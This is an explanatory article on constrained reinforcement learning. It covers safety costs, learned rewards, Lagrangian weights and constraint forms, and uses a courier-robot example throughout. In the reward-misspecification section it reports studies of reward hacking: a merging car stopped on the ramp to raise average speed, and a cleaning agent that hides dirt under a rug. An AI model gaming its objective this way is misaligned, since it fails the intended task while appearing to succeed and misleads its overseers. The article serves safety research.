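# Combining fixed safety costs with learned task objectives in constrained reinforcement learning

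## What are safety terms and task terms, and why fix one and learn the other?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a job well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. The agent can be a robot, a character in a simulator or a language model. Every such design has three components. The safety term measures harm or rule-breaking, and designers often write it before training begins, for instance as a cost of 1 each time a robot hits something. The task term measures success at the job, and designers often have to learn it from data or human feedback because few jobs come with a formula for success. The third component, a rule, combines the two terms into one objective or selects which one applies at a given moment.

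Reinforcement learning itself is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, meaning the facts about its situation that bear on what happens next, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug, with positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. In current systems this is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action available in a state. The rewards along one run add up to the return, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones. Chance enters through both the world and the policy, so two runs of the same policy can give different returns, and training aims at the average:

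J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over runs. This average is the expected return. The usual mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process, so named because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

### Costs and cost limits

In the mug example one number carries both the job and the damage. A constrained Markov decision process splits them. Alongside the reward, the agent receives a cost c at each step, and the expected cost J_C(π) is the same kind of average with costs in place of rewards. The problem is then to

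maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d, the cost limit, is the largest expected cost a policy may incur. The formalism dates from the 1990s. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making it the standard way to state safety requirements, and built the simulated robot environments of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) around it. They pointed out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point: beyond it, pushing the cost lower no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit expresses that point directly. Recent algorithms, such as the one in *SGPC* (2026), still start from the same problem.

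The limit applies to an average, so a single run can exceed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the expected-cost limit among the most popular. Stricter versions require the agent to stay within the limit on every run or at every step. Another version, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts for humanoid and aerial robots, requires the robot to remain in a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. A suitable expected-cost limit can guarantee this, because the probability of at least one unsafe event never exceeds the expected number of such events. But meeting the probability requirement does not guarantee a low expected cost. A robot that has fifty collisions on one run in a hundred, and none on the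 others, is safe with probability 0.99 but averages half a collision per run.

### A courier robot

Suppose a courier robot is at its depot with a parcel. It can take a short route through a crowded yard, take a long route around it, or stay where it is.

| Option | Expected reward per trip | Collision probability per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.10 |
| Long route | 6 | 0.01 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |

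A collision has a cost of 1 and a trip has at most one, so the expected cost of an option equals its collision probability. The rewards do not include a penalty for collisions. The cost limit d is 0.04 per trip. The robot can choose differently each day, so a policy here is a set of probabilities. If the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route with probability q, the problem is to maximise 10p + 6q subject to 0.10p + 0.01q ≤ 0.04 and p + q ≤ 1.

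Suppose also that the collision cost comes from a hand-written rule attached to a bumper sensor, and the rewards come from a model trained on customers' judgements of past deliveries. The safety term is then fixed, and the task term is learned.

### Function, weight, limit and selector

The words "fixed" and "learned" can apply to four separate things in such a design, and a single system often mixes them.

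The most obvious is the function that turns events into a number. A collision sensor is the plainest fixed case. By default, the environments in Safety Gym return a cost of 1 when the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise, and training never alters that rule. A reward model learned from human comparisons is very different. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to the answers, on the assumption that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

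exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards the network predicts, summed over each clip. New comparisons kept arriving while the policy trained, so the reward function itself moved during training.

A harm classifier for a language model is learned from human data but stays fixed while the language model trains against it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check answers against 14 categories of harm and rank pairs of answers by harmlessness, then trained a cost model on the results. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes training a language model against "static" cost and preference models of this kind. The cost model can still change between training runs. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds and trained it again in each.

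The weight on the safety cost, or multiplier λ, sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, held it at 2.0 throughout the training of a simulated cleaning robot. Many algorithms instead adjust it during training, so *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes it as "a learned penalty coefficient". A fixed cost function gives no protection if its weight is badly wrong. With λ at zero, for example, even a perfect collision sensor has no influence on what the robot learns.

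People usually set the limit d by hand. Ray and colleagues call it a human-selected parameter, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise describes a predefined limit for language models, with a λ that changes during training. This makes sense because the limit represents how much harm people will accept, which a robot's delivery logs don't show.

The last component is the selector, which determines which objective, or which weighting of objectives, applies at a given moment. It can be a hand-written rule, such as one that switches to a braking routine when an obstacle comes within a metre, or a trained network.

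### Reasons to fix the safety term, and the price

Engineers can inspect a fixed term before the robot moves. The review *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a closed-form expression that a program can check numerically, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for such an expression and engineers must learn a function to do the checking. A bumper rule is explicit, while a frozen harm classifier is implicit. Engineers can only partly inspect the classifier, because they can test it repeatedly and get the same scores each time but cannot read its rule from its parameters.

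A fixed term also keeps its meaning during training. Christiano and colleagues had to favour training algorithms that cope with a changing reward. A changing cost would be a bigger problem for a constraint, because the limit is in the same units as the cost. If the courier's cost function drifted until a collision scored 0.5 instead of 1, a limit of 0.04 would allow twice as many collisions, and the reported figures would not show the change.

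Disasters are also rare in task data. On the long route, the courier has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a collision, so a designer who tried to learn the collision cost from those logs might have no examples. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem with language models. As training continued, their model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts from public datasets, and from the second round researchers had to attack it deliberately to find prompts that still exposed weaknesses. Having plenty of task data does not solve the problem either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that plan with learned predictive models, points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action.

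Ray and colleagues also conjecture that safety costs are easier to reuse across tasks than reward functions. A cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another.

The main drawback of writing the safety cost by hand is that it can leave out harms. A bumper rule puts no cost on blocking a fire exit or forcing a pedestrian into the road, and a hand-written cost can even encourage harm that its designers did not foresee. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data too, with the same techniques they use for rewards. This is a good defence of keeping the two terms separate, but a much weaker defence of writing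 the safety term by hand, because it answers the objection by replacing the hand-written cost with a learned one.

### Reasons to learn the task term, and the price

Nobody knows how to write the reward for many tasks, including two that Christiano and colleagues mention, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People can still recognise a good result, even one they could not demonstrate themselves. The team used 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought performance close to that of agents trained on the true reward.

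But a learned task term is an estimate, and it is reliable only near the behaviour that people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite a similar result from other Atari games, where training against a frozen reward predictor eventually led to high predicted scores and low actual ones.

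These results are also relevant to frozen safety classifiers. Freezing a classifier stops it from drifting, but the policy keeps changing and can move towards behaviour that the classifier's training data never covered. A hand-written bumper rule avoids this weakness because it does not depend on a sample of past behaviour.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an agent trains on, called the proxy reward, and the one its designers want, called the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the mismatch as the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given state and action, and traces it both to hand-written objectives and to rewards learned from noisy or inconsistent human preferences. Learning the task term therefore changes the source of the errors but does not remove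 them.

Pan and colleagues sort the errors into three types. A proxy may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, as when a traffic controller's reward penalises hard acceleration too lightly. It may measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Or it may cover too small an area. For example, a city that measures speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets.

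Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while failing the intended one. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a learned policy controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Policies with small neural networks merged the car, which slightly slowed the vehicles behind it, while policies with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it made the average commute much longer because the car on the ramp never arrived.

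Osei built a smaller example on a five-by-five grid, where a cleaning robot's reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor does not register as dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded policy that always used the rug averaged a final sensor score of 24.0 and disposed of nothing, while a policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces. An agent trained only on the sensor score, on one fixed layout, learned to cover dirt and delivered none to the bin.

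*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 under both rewards, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists and the pair is unhackable. That result relies on the robot having a short list of fixed cleaning plans. If the policies considered include every way of choosing actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

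The definition concerns what could go wrong, but a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking in practice. Pan and colleagues tested nine misspecified rewards across four simulated environments, and the true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In most of the nine, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a designer who finds that the two usually agree still knows little about what further training will do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains that the agreement holds for the behaviour of some existing policy, and optimising the proxy can move the agent to behaviour where the two no longer agree.

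## When can a single weighted reward replace a safety constraint?

The simplest way to combine a task reward r with a safety cost c is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train an ordinary agent on the result, r − λc. Standard training software can run unchanged because the agent still receives one number per step. Whether this weighted reward can replace a safety constraint depends on where the cost limit is set, what kinds of policy the agent may use and how rare the harm is.

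### The courier robot with a weighted reward

A collision has a safety cost of 1, so the courier's weighted score for a trip is 10 − 0.10λ by the short route and 6 − 0.01λ by the long route, compared with 0 for staying at the depot. An agent that maximises this score makes the same choice every day.

| Weight λ | Choice | Expected reward per trip | Expected collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
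| Below 44.4 | Always the short route | 10 | 0.10 |
| Between 44.4 and 600 | Always the long route | 6 | 0.01 |
| Above 600 | Always the depot | 0 | 0 |

The short route earns 4 more reward than the long one but adds 0.09 collisions, so the long route scores higher once the penalty per collision exceeds 4/0.09, or about 44.4. Above 6/0.01 = 600, both routes have negative scores.

Always taking the short route exceeds the limit of 0.04 collisions per trip, while always taking the long route uses only a quarter of it. The best policy mixes the two. If the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, it reaches the limit when 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.04, so p = 1/3. It then earns 7.33 per trip on average, about a fifth more than if it always took the long route.

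No weight makes the one-third mixture the only best policy. Just below 44.4, the robot always takes the short route and has two and a half times as many collisions as the limit allows. Just above 44.4, it always takes the long route and earns 1.33 less task reward per trip than the mixture. At 44.4, both routes and every mixture of them score 5.56, so the one-third mixture is no better than always taking the short route under the weighted reward.

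The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays the three moves equally often, Alice can expect to break even whatever she does. But unless she also plays them equally often, Bob can change his play to take advantage. In a constrained problem, the weight λ has Bob's role. Keeping λ fixed is like Bob never changing his play, while algorithms that adjust λ during training allow it to react.

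A fixed weight works when the constrained optimum is one of the three pure options. If the limit were 0.01, the best policy would be to take the long route every time, and any λ between 44.4 and 600 would produce it. If the limit were zero, the best policy would be to stay at the depot, and any λ above 600 would produce it. A fixed weight also works for any limit of 0.10 or more, but at all other limits the optimum is a mixture of the options.

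A single weight can still fail when mixtures are forbidden. According to the blog post, random choices are hard to defend where people expect decisions to be reproducible and explainable, as in autonomous driving. Suppose the courier's owner bans mixtures and adds a middle route with a reward of 7 and a collision probability of 0.04. This is now the best single route within the limit. It scores higher than the short route only if λ is above 50, and higher than the long route only if λ is below 33.3, so no weight selects it.

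*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same point about neural networks. In a convex problem, the trade-off curve between objective and constraint has no dents, and the right weight makes the constrained solution an optimal solution of the weighted problem. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the curve can have dents, and no weight can reach the solutions inside them. Designers cannot easily check for a dent, because they would need to know the curve around the limit, which requires solving the constrained problem.

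Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70 per cent gave 74 per cent accuracy, although 84 per cent was possible with the average at exactly 70 per cent. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works. In another test, which required a network to do without half of its parameters, a bisection search for the weight took seven full training runs.

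They also object that a weight hides decisions about safety. Raising a limit from 0.04 to 0.05 visibly relaxes a requirement, but lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, even though lowering λ from 50 to 40 makes the courier's collisions ten times as frequent. Their criticism applies only to firm requirements, and they accept that a penalty suits a quantity people are willing to trade off, such as smoothness of motion.

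### What a single reward can express

A form other than r − λc might work better for the courier's reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify when this is true. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) answer the question directly for tasks with several objectives and scalar Markovian rewards, which give one number per step and depend only on the current state and action.

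Their result depends on defining a task as a ranking of all possible policies. A reward expresses the task if expected return ranks the policies in the same order. A constraint ranks every policy within the limit above every policy over it. It ranks policies within the limit from most to least task reward, and policies over the limit from least to most cost.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a single scalar Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. No weighted sum can reproduce the constraint ranking, and so no single reward can, unless the limit excludes every policy or none, or the two rewards already rank policies identically. A single reward also cannot reproduce lexicographic objectives, which put one reward strictly before another, or objectives that maximise the lowest of several rewards.

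The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. Each number measures how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting less. For any Markovian reward, the expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair, so it is a linear function of the list.

Now suppose that a single reward reproduces a ranking that depends only on the returns J₁, …, Jₖ. Two policies that agree on all k returns must tie in the ranking, so they must also have the same single return J. Skalse and Abate extend this property from the lists that policies can produce to the whole space those lists span. They can do this because some achievable lists can be changed slightly in any direction within that space and remain achievable. A linear function that depends only on k other linear functions must be a weighted sum of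 them, so J = w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ for some weights.

The courier example shows why a limit fails this test. The constraint ranks the one-third mixture above both the short route, which breaks the limit, and the long route, which earns less. No single reward can produce this ranking, because the mixture's score would be an average of the two routes' scores, and an average cannot be higher than both.

A weaker definition of a task would change the result. Skalse and Abate note that if a reward only has to make one desired policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But the designer would already have to know the right policy, and the method does not cover mixtures such as the courier's. Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger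 definition because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They also describe work by Shuwa Miura, who defined a task by sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies and found that constrained Markov decision processes can still express strictly more tasks than Markovian rewards.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) similarly concludes that a single fixed reward is not generally enough for a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. It recasts these problems as a game between the policy and the reward, where a single reward is enough at each moment as long as it keeps changing.

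None of this measures how much reward a designer loses in practice by using a fixed weight, and Skalse and Abate leave a general bound on the loss as an open question. In the courier example, a designer who errs on the side of safety loses a modest 1.33 out of 7.33 per trip. The theorem is strong evidence against treating a weight and a limit as interchangeable, but a designer who can accept the lost reward may still reasonably use a weight.

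### When a large penalty is exact

If the agent must never fail, a large enough penalty can recover the constrained optimum exactly. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must avoid a set of failure states in a deterministic environment. Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before a wall. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. The agent receives its usual task reward, minus a penalty M when it fails.

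They assume that every lost state leads to failure within T steps, whatever the agent does. Under that assumption they prove that a finite threshold M* exists, and that for every penalty above it, every optimal policy is safe and also earns as much as any safe policy can. When time moves in steps, the threshold is

M* = [R_lost · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

Here R_lost is the highest reward per step in a lost state, R_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not keep the agent in the kernel, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that does. V_min is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel. The bracket is an upper bound on what the agent could gain by giving up safety. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of the penalty, which can arrive up to T steps later.

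Discounting can make the threshold very large. With γ = 0.9, dividing by γ^T multiplies the bracket by about 3 if failure is 10 steps away, 194 if it is 50 steps away and nearly 38,000 if it is 100 steps away. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest lost state that designers can identify. In theory any penalty above M* works equally well, but they warn that very large ones can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically unstable.

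The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In one of their simulations, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and its task is to settle at a particular distance. When the reward is 1 for resting there and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. When the reward is 1 for being near that distance at any speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because the satellite can collect reward while passing through on its way to failure. A penalty that would otherwise be large enough can therefore be too small if the task reward is poorly specified. This is a particular risk when the task reward is learned, since a new version of the reward model may give more reward to dangerous states than the version the designers used to choose the penalty.

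Massiani and colleagues say the result does not extend to limits above zero. In their two-state example, the only suitable penalty makes every mixture of the safe and unsafe actions equally good, the same tie as in the courier example. They expect the result to carry over to systems with random disturbances if the agent can still avoid failure whatever the disturbances do. If it cannot, they expect penalties to make the policy worse. The courier cannot rule out failure on either route, so it makes no deliveries under a zero limit or a weight above 600. Their analysis leaves open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy.

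### Rare accidents and noisy learning

The courier has enough collisions to learn from. Serious road accidents are much rarer, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that this makes a penalty almost useless for teaching a car to avoid them. They consider runs of driving that score between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one. If the probability of an accident is ε, accidents lower the average score by εr. When εr is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can score higher on average. To keep the accident probability below ε, r must therefore be much larger than 1/ε. They suggest one in a billion as an acceptable probability, so the penalty has to be many billions.

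A penalty of that size makes the learning signal very noisy. The variance of the score is roughly εr², which is larger than r once r exceeds 1/ε. If collisions on both of the courier's routes became a thousand times rarer, the weight at which the robot switches routes would rise from 44.4 to about 44,400. The average penalty on the short route would still be 4.4 per trip, but it would come as a single penalty of 44,400 about once in 10,000 trips. The variance of the score would rise roughly a thousandfold, and so would the number of trips the robot needs to estimate the average score to a given accuracy.

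The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline from the score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. Any method that learns from average scores also has to wait for accidents, which takes 1/ε runs on average, or a billion at their suggested rate. Designers could penalise near misses to give the learner more frequent feedback, but a policy could learn to avoid near misses without avoiding accidents.

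One proposal for self-driving cars takes safety out of the learned objective altogether. A learned policy observes the traffic and outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle indicating whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep its distance. A planner with no learned components then turns the desires into a path for the next second, with ten points a tenth of a second apart.

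The planner scores each candidate path with a weighted sum of costs. The cost for giving way, for example, is zero if the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle, and rises the earlier it arrives. The planner chooses the lowest-cost path that satisfies hard constraints, which forbid leaving the road or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The weighted sum now trades off only speed, comfort and right of way. Since no desire set by the learned policy can override the hard constraints, the policy does not need a billion-point penalty to keep it safe.

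Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and some have to cross over. They initialised the policy by imitating human drivers, then trained it in a simulator against copies of itself for ten rounds. The system relied on proprietary software and data, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. It shows that the design can handle a difficult negotiation but does not measure an accident rate. The protection also depends on the car's sensors and its predictions of where other vehicles will go. If another driver brakes unexpectedly, a path that satisfies every constraint in the planner can still end in a collision.

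### Forms of constraint

An expected-cost limit also permits more harm than its wording might suggest. With a limit of 0.04, the courier may average about 40 collisions per 1,000 trips. Under the best policy, about 33 of these happen on the short route and 7 on the long one. Because the limit applies only to the average, the courier would have more than 40 collisions in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trips. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise methods that limit expected violation costs because they leave the probability of reaching an unsafe state too high for driving.

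An average also lets safe runs offset dangerous ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent starts in either a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns task reward but uses up safety credit, while starting on the right adds credit. If the agent always starts on the left, the constraint forbids the move. If it starts on the right in a quarter of runs, the best policy makes the move in a third of the runs that start on the left, even though the move is just as dangerous.

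Other forms of constraint differ in what they average over. The table applies five of them to the courier, with limits chosen for illustration.

| Constraint | Requirement | Best policy for the courier | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of at most 0.04 collisions per trip | Short route on a third of trips, long route on the rest | 7.33 |
| Robust | The same limit, even if collisions are twice as likely as estimated | Short route on a ninth of trips, long route on the rest | 6.44 |
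| Tail risk | Average of at most 0.04 over the worst tenth of trips | Long route on 40 per cent of trips, depot on the rest | 2.40 |
| Chance | At most a 5 per cent chance of any collision in 1,000 trips | Five trips by the long route, if the robot fixes its routes in advance | 0.03 |
| Every state | No possibility of a collision on any trip | Depot | 0 |

A robust constraint must hold in every version of the environment that the designers consider plausible. It is useful when they doubt their estimates, for example if they measured the courier's collision rates in a simulator.

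Tail-risk constraints usually limit the conditional value-at-risk, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the expected value in the tail of a distribution beyond a chosen confidence level. At the 90 per cent level, this is the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes. A designer cannot simply build such caution into the reward for each step. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards that rank all possible runs identically can differ only in the scale and starting point of their returns. A Markovian reward therefore cannot keep the same ranking while making large returns count for progressively less. Economists usually use such diminishing value to model risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate note exceptions in particular environments,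 where many runs are impossible.

The table assumes that the courier fixes its routes in advance. Otherwise, because a chance constraint ignores how many collisions a bad run contains, the courier could stay at the depot for 95 per cent of its 1,000-trip runs and take the short route on every trip in the rest. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods avoid solving chance constraints directly. Some use the stricter expected-cost limit instead. For the courier, that limit is an average of 0.05 collisions per 1,000 trips. It rules out this strategy and again leaves an average of about five trips by the long route.

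A limit can also apply to the total cost of every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on the total into a rule for each step, by tracking the remaining budget and never exceeding it. *Saute RL* (2022) adds information about the remaining budget to the agent's state and describes the resulting guarantee as much stronger than a limit on the average or on conditional value-at-risk. Adding this information also qualifies the negative result of Skalse and Abate, who assume that the states stay the same, because a reward that depends on the remaining budget can express limits that a reward based on the original state cannot.

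The strictest constraints apply in every state or at every step. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) point out that neither weighted rewards nor the usual methods of adjusting λ guarantee that an agent always obeys its constraints. They instead restrict the agent's actions while it learns the value of each one. They tested this on simulated highway driving with rules for safety, comfort and keeping right.

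Stricter forms usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe and the courier's falling earnings illustrate. The right choice depends on the harm. An average suits scuffed paintwork, where forty small incidents are about forty times as bad as one, but not injuries to pedestrians, where few people would accept a bad run because the others went well. The available software also influences the choice. Wachi and colleagues found that most algorithms in the widely used public libraries handle either an expected-cost limit or a limit on the total cost of every run, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods with provable guarantees typically support only restricted classes of constraint.

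## How does training set the weight on safety?

Designers can often say how much harm they will accept, but they rarely know which weight λ will produce that amount. Most algorithms therefore adjust λ during training, raising it when the agent's measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), these Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning for agents that do not plan with a learned model of their environment.

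### The Lagrangian and the price of safety

The Lagrangian is a single expression that contains the reward, the cost and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0

Suppose one player chooses the policy to make L as large as possible, and an opponent who sees the policy then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost J_C(π) exceeds the limit d, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which makes L equal to J_R(π). The first player therefore has to stay within the limit, and the best achievable result is the constrained optimum.

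Training reverses the order of play. For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises the weighted reward r − λc. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L for a given λ. The algorithm searches for the λ that makes g lowest. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − J_C(π), so a downhill step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The maximum with zero rules out a negative weight, which would reward harm.

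For the courier, g(λ) is the highest of the three options' weighted scores, plus 0.04λ. It falls from 10 at λ = 0 to a minimum of 7.33 at λ = 44.4, then rises. This minimum equals the reward of the one-third mixture.

The weight at that lowest point is also the reward gained for each additional collision allowed. If the owner raised the limit from 0.04 to 0.05, the robot could take the short route on four trips in nine instead of three and would gain 0.44 more reward per trip, or 44.4 per additional collision. The weight depends on the limit. Below 0.01 it is 600, because raising the limit lets the robot leave the depot more often, and above 0.10 it is zero, because the limit no longer restricts anything.

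The right λ also depends on the task reward. If a retrained reward model doubled every reward, the right λ would double to 88.9, but the right limit would still be 0.04. This is a strong reason to adjust λ automatically when the cost is fixed and the reward is learned. The owner sets the limit in units of the fixed cost, and λ is readjusted during training whenever the reward changes.

Many algorithms train two critics, one network that predicts an action's future reward and another that predicts its future cost. As *SGPC* describes, the policy then shifts towards actions for which the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost is high. Stooke and colleagues keep the two predictions separate because λ can change rapidly, and a single critic trained on the combined score would be out of date after every change.

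Errors in the critics can distort the balance even when λ is right. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) trained agents on 24 configurations of Safety Gym, with rewards for the task and penalties for touching obstacles. Two common algorithms, SAC and TD3, push the policy towards whatever action the critic rates highest. This favours actions that the critic overrates, and corrections for the overrating can go too far. The resulting errors affected rewards and penalties unequally, and the agents typically did well at the task only when the penalties were close to zero. An alternative that does not maximise the critic's output learned much more reliably.

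### The courier's multiplier cycle

Suppose the courier makes 1,000 trips between updates, with η = 100 and λ starting at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it immediately learns the best policy for each λ and that its designers know its exact collision rate. The short route's collision rate is 0.06 above the limit, so λ rises by 6 per update and reaches 48 after eight updates. This is above 44.4, so the courier switches to the long route. The collision rate there is 0.03 below the limit, so λ falls by 3 per update, to 45 and then 42. The courier then returns to the short route, and the next update raises λ to 48 again.

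| λ | Route | Expected reward per trip | Expected collisions per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Long | 6 | 0.01 | −3 |
| 45 | Long | 6 | 0.01 | −3 |
| 42 | Short | 10 | 0.10 | +6 |
| Average over the cycle | | 7.33 | 0.04 | 0 |

The averages match the constrained optimum exactly, but no single policy in the cycle does. If the owner stops training at an arbitrary moment and deploys the latest policy, there is a one in three chance that the robot will always take the short route and break the limit. Otherwise it will always take the long route and earn less than it could.

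### The zero-duality-gap theorem

The lowest value of g is never less than the reward of the constrained optimum, but in many optimisation problems it is greater. The difference is the duality gap. If the gap is positive, the search over λ leads towards a reward that no permitted policy can earn.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps its costs strictly below the limit. When costs cannot be negative, no policy can stay strictly below a limit of zero, so the second condition fails.

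Their proof treats the best achievable reward as a function of the limit and shows that this curve has no dents. As in the argument of Skalse and Abate, a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state determines its expected reward and cost. Any average of two achievable lists is also achievable, so for the best policies at any two limits, some policy has a list halfway between theirs. Its reward and cost are also halfway between theirs, so the curve cannot sag below the straight line joining the points for those two limits. The courier's middle route created a dent only because the owner had banned mixtures.

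A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the error this introduces. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of ε, the reward found through λ falls short of the optimum by at most

(B₀ + λ′B) · ε/(1 − γ)

Here B₀ and B are bounds on the reward and cost at each step, and λ′ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99, the last factor multiplies ε by 100. The paper acknowledges that most networks in use do not meet the condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent an even chance of steering left or right around an obstacle.

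They tested the theory on a grid where an agent has to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shortest path uses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, and shrank more slowly when they made only one approximate policy improvement per update. The agent could not learn a successful policy when they forced it to treat large groups of neighbouring squares as identical.

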